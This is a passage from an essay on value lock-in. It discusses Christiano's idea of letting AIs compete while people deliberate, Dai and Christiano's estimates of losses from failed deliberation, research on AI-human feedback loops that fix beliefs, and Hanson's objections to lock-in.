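Christiano proposed decoupling deliberation from competition so that slow reflection could survive fast competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning about the world, and talking with others to resolve disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He worries that competition pushes people towards whichever ideologies spread best, while deliberation helps them adopt views they really believe.

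Carla and Dan could try to protect their deliberation by agreeing to stop competing until they had settled their differences. But they would have to stop almost everything, including any economic growth that might give one of them an advantage later. Under decoupling, they instead leave the competing to their AIs. The AIs earn money, build influence and keep their owners safe, while Carla and Dan take as long as they like to think. When they know what they want, they tell the AIs what to use the influence for. If the AIs do their job well, Carla's conclusions won't depend much on how the contest is going.

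This works best for activities that people can leave to someone else. Carla doesn't need to understand how her AI runs a factory, and the factory doesn't need to change her values. Persuasion is different, as Christiano admitted, because it belongs to both deliberation and competition. People need to hear from others who know things they don't, and the best case for a view often comes from someone who takes it seriously. But the same conversations let each side mislead the other, or leave out whatever might weaken its case. They may also push people to become smarter faster than they would like, to avoid being outwitted. Christiano didn't think intent alignment solves this, and he wasn't sure there was any clean answer.

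Christiano's partial answers were that people could split up and deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time, or agree early on not to manipulate each other. Separation would protect Ben from Anna, but it would cut him off from Carla's objections and leave Anna's community with no critics. When the groups met again, neither could be sure that the other hadn't decided, while they were apart, to take advantage of it. He suggested that they might share detailed records of what had happened to them, or join new communities built for the purpose.

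The people who benefit from persuasion would also have to accept these arrangements. Christiano expected that anyone with a large advertising budget, or a position that sounds good in a shouting match, might use that advantage while it lasted to prevent decoupling. Anna's doctrine would lose more than most, because its main strength is recruiting.

If Carla and Dan negotiate slowly while their AIs compete quickly, Carla or Dan may have won before they agree on anything. The winner then has much less reason to be fair. Christiano suggested that they could agree in advance not to look at the result, and he was less worried about this timing problem than about persuasion.

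### Two guesses about the cost

In the comments, Dai doubted that people can deliberate well without competition. He thought present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies without them lost wars or feared they would. Beliefs also work partly as signals, like clothes, so standards of reasoning might drift as fashions do if there were no competition to correct them.

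Dai then asked what fraction of the future's potential value humanity would lose because people failed to deliberate correctly. For example, people might never recover from a bad idea, or they might fall for one and then ask their AIs to lock it in. He guessed that the loss would be "easily >50%".

Christiano guessed that humanity would lose 10% of the potential value to "easy" failures and a further 10% to "hard" ones, after warning that the categories had fuzzy borders. Easy failures are those that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and he thought competition might cut the loss from them by perhaps half. Most of the hard failures would remain even with competition. His numbers give a total loss of about 20%, or about 15% if competition halves the loss from easy failures.

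Both men were estimating the expected loss from every kind of failed deliberation, not the probability of lock-in or the chance that a proselytizing view takes over. That loss includes mistakes unrelated to proselytizing, so Anna's case can account for only part of either figure. But Christiano said the main driver of his first 10% was people's ability to lock in a suboptimal view, and he called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He thought totalitarian governments accounted for only a small minority of that risk.

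The disagreement is mostly about whether people recover from bad ideas. Christiano had said he saw little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. Dai thought Christiano's numbers implied that nearly everyone would eventually "snap out of" their bad ideas, and asked what made him so sure. Dai conceded that there was no direct evidence, since nobody can see the far future, but said he could already see severe backsliding. He mentioned people close to him who were certain that the 2020 American election had been stolen and could not be talked out of it. A few years of stubbornness can't settle whether people recover over centuries, but it does suggest that recovery could be too slow if people can soon make their beliefs permanent.

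Christiano was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. That seems more promising than restricting persuasion, because Anna could still write to Ben and he could still believe her. Ben just could not make himself unable to leave her church. The abolitionists could also still have mailed their pamphlets. But people want some commitments to bind. A constitution that bans slavery is supposed to be hard to change, and a rule would have to distinguish it from one that bans leaving Anna's church.

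### Lock-in without missionaries

According to some recent models, beliefs could become fixed even if nobody tried to spread them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a group of people who each gather evidence about an unknown quantity and also consult the same AI. The AI learns from what they believe and tells them what it has learned. They treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it back to them.

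Suppose there are n people, the AI gives each person's opinion a weight of p, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of q. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by n × p × q. If this product is more than 1, the recycled confidence outgrows the new evidence, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 people, weights of 0.2 multiply the recycled confidence by four on each trip, while weights of 0.05 cut it to a quarter and the group finds the truth. A larger population raises the product if the weights stay the same, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust each opinion less when a group is larger.

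Qiu and colleagues also had 100 simulated people, all played by a small language model, discuss four political and social topics with an AI authority that summarised the group's own beliefs. On every topic the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. The evidence from real users was less clear. The researchers measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts were in users' messages from 837,989 conversations, held with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend also worsened when new versions of the models arrived. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops happened.

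Personal assistants could hold people back in another way. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person whose surroundings keep changing and whose assistant has learned what the person used to value. The person slowly adapts to the surroundings, while the assistant pulls them back towards its picture of them. Let w be how quickly the person adapts, α how strongly the assistant pulls, and λ how quickly it updates its picture. For one person and one assistant, the person lags behind the changing surroundings by

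(α + λ) / (λw)

steps of the model. With their default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. An assistant that updates five times as fast reduces the lag to 24, and one that updates five times as slowly raises it to 120. After a sudden change, people with a strong, slow assistant can get stuck in what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. They keep using the assistant because it agrees with them, though both of them are now out of date.

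An assistant like this would make it harder for Anna to convert Ben, since it would keep pulling him back towards his old values. If he converted anyway, the assistant would gradually learn his new values and then pull him back to them whenever he had doubts. It would slow both conversion and departure, which would delay the doctrine's spread without necessarily changing its final share. It would also slow changes of mind that came from careful thought. However, in the model, each environment has a best set of values, which people gradually learn. That assumption may be reasonable for practical norms, but it's much harder to defend for religion. The results come from equations and simulations, with no data from real users.

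These loops may be easier to break than a campaign by committed believers. In a simulated exchange between humans and an AI, *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested models trained to give less weight to reports that only repeat earlier ones. The training reduced how far beliefs drifted, how badly the models responded to new evidence afterwards, and how wrong their final beliefs were. Average reductions across these three measures ranged from 65% to 77% for one family of models and from 79% to 91% for another. A company could adopt this training without deciding which doctrines are true, but it would do little about Anna, whose assistant can keep giving Ben new arguments. Involving people may also help. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AIs lost diversity as they revised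 stories, while mixed groups of humans and AIs balanced creativity and diversity better.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson doubts that AGI would make values permanent. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values still change a great deal. Software doesn't age, he says, but it "consistently rots". He also argues that living for ever wouldn't help anyone take over the world, since it is easy to imagine immortals competing with one another. He thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one AI suddenly becoming far more capable than everybody else, and he considers that unlikely. He expects that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

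The last point matters little here, because Finnveden and colleagues would count a billion years as lock-in. The others matter more. No organisation has kept its values for even a thousand years without reinterpreting them. Finnveden and colleagues would answer that no organisation has been able to reload its founders and ask them what they meant. That is a real difference, but it relies on untested technology, so Hanson's examples are a good reason to doubt that lock-in would be easy.

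MacAskill acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", in which humanity has to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replied that a central power strong enough to hold back competition for centuries, so that everyone could reflect, might itself lock in humanity's values. He thought values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. He suspected that many people favour it because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose in open competition. He also doubted that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past.

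This objection applies directly to protection against Anna. An authority that could stop every AI conversion campaign would have to judge which changes of mind were legitimate, and its own values would be hard to challenge. But Hanson would prefer more competition, which is the danger the argument about persuasion describes. He seems less troubled than Christiano that competition might determine humanity's values. A ban on irreversible commitments would need less power than a centuries-long pause, although someone would still have to enforce it.

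### Rivals, and winners who keep thinking

A single doctrine may never win. Christians and Muslims have both sought converts for more than a thousand years, and neither religion has absorbed the other. If several proselytizing views kept losing members to each other, the balance between them would keep shifting, and undecided people would keep hearing more than one side.

Value lock-in could still happen while doctrines compete. By definition, it requires only that the range of values among powerful actors becomes much narrower, so three zealous doctrines could together exclude all others. The rivalry could also end in a permanent stalemate. MacAskill describes a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that every group keeps what it has indefinitely. The equivalent for Anna's doctrine would be for each group to make its own members' beliefs permanent, leaving nobody to convert.

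A more hopeful possibility is that the winners would keep thinking, and that Anna's descendants might one day examine the duty to convert others and drop it. Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution that they couldn't later change, and that most people might reach fairly similar conclusions if they thought for long enough. MacAskill allows that even a world dictator might reflect at length or give up power. But he thinks extensive reflection is less likely under a dictator, because moral progress often depends on having to answer people who disagree. A doctrine that had converted nearly everyone would have the same problem, because its members could think for as long as they liked and still seldom hear a serious objection.

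In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that we should not expect people to converge on the right moral views even under reasonably good conditions, by which they mean ones without a major obstacle such as early lock-in. If they are right, starting points matter even for people who never stop reflecting. A world that began its long reflection with nine tenths of its people in Anna's church might well reach different moral views from a world that began with one tenth.
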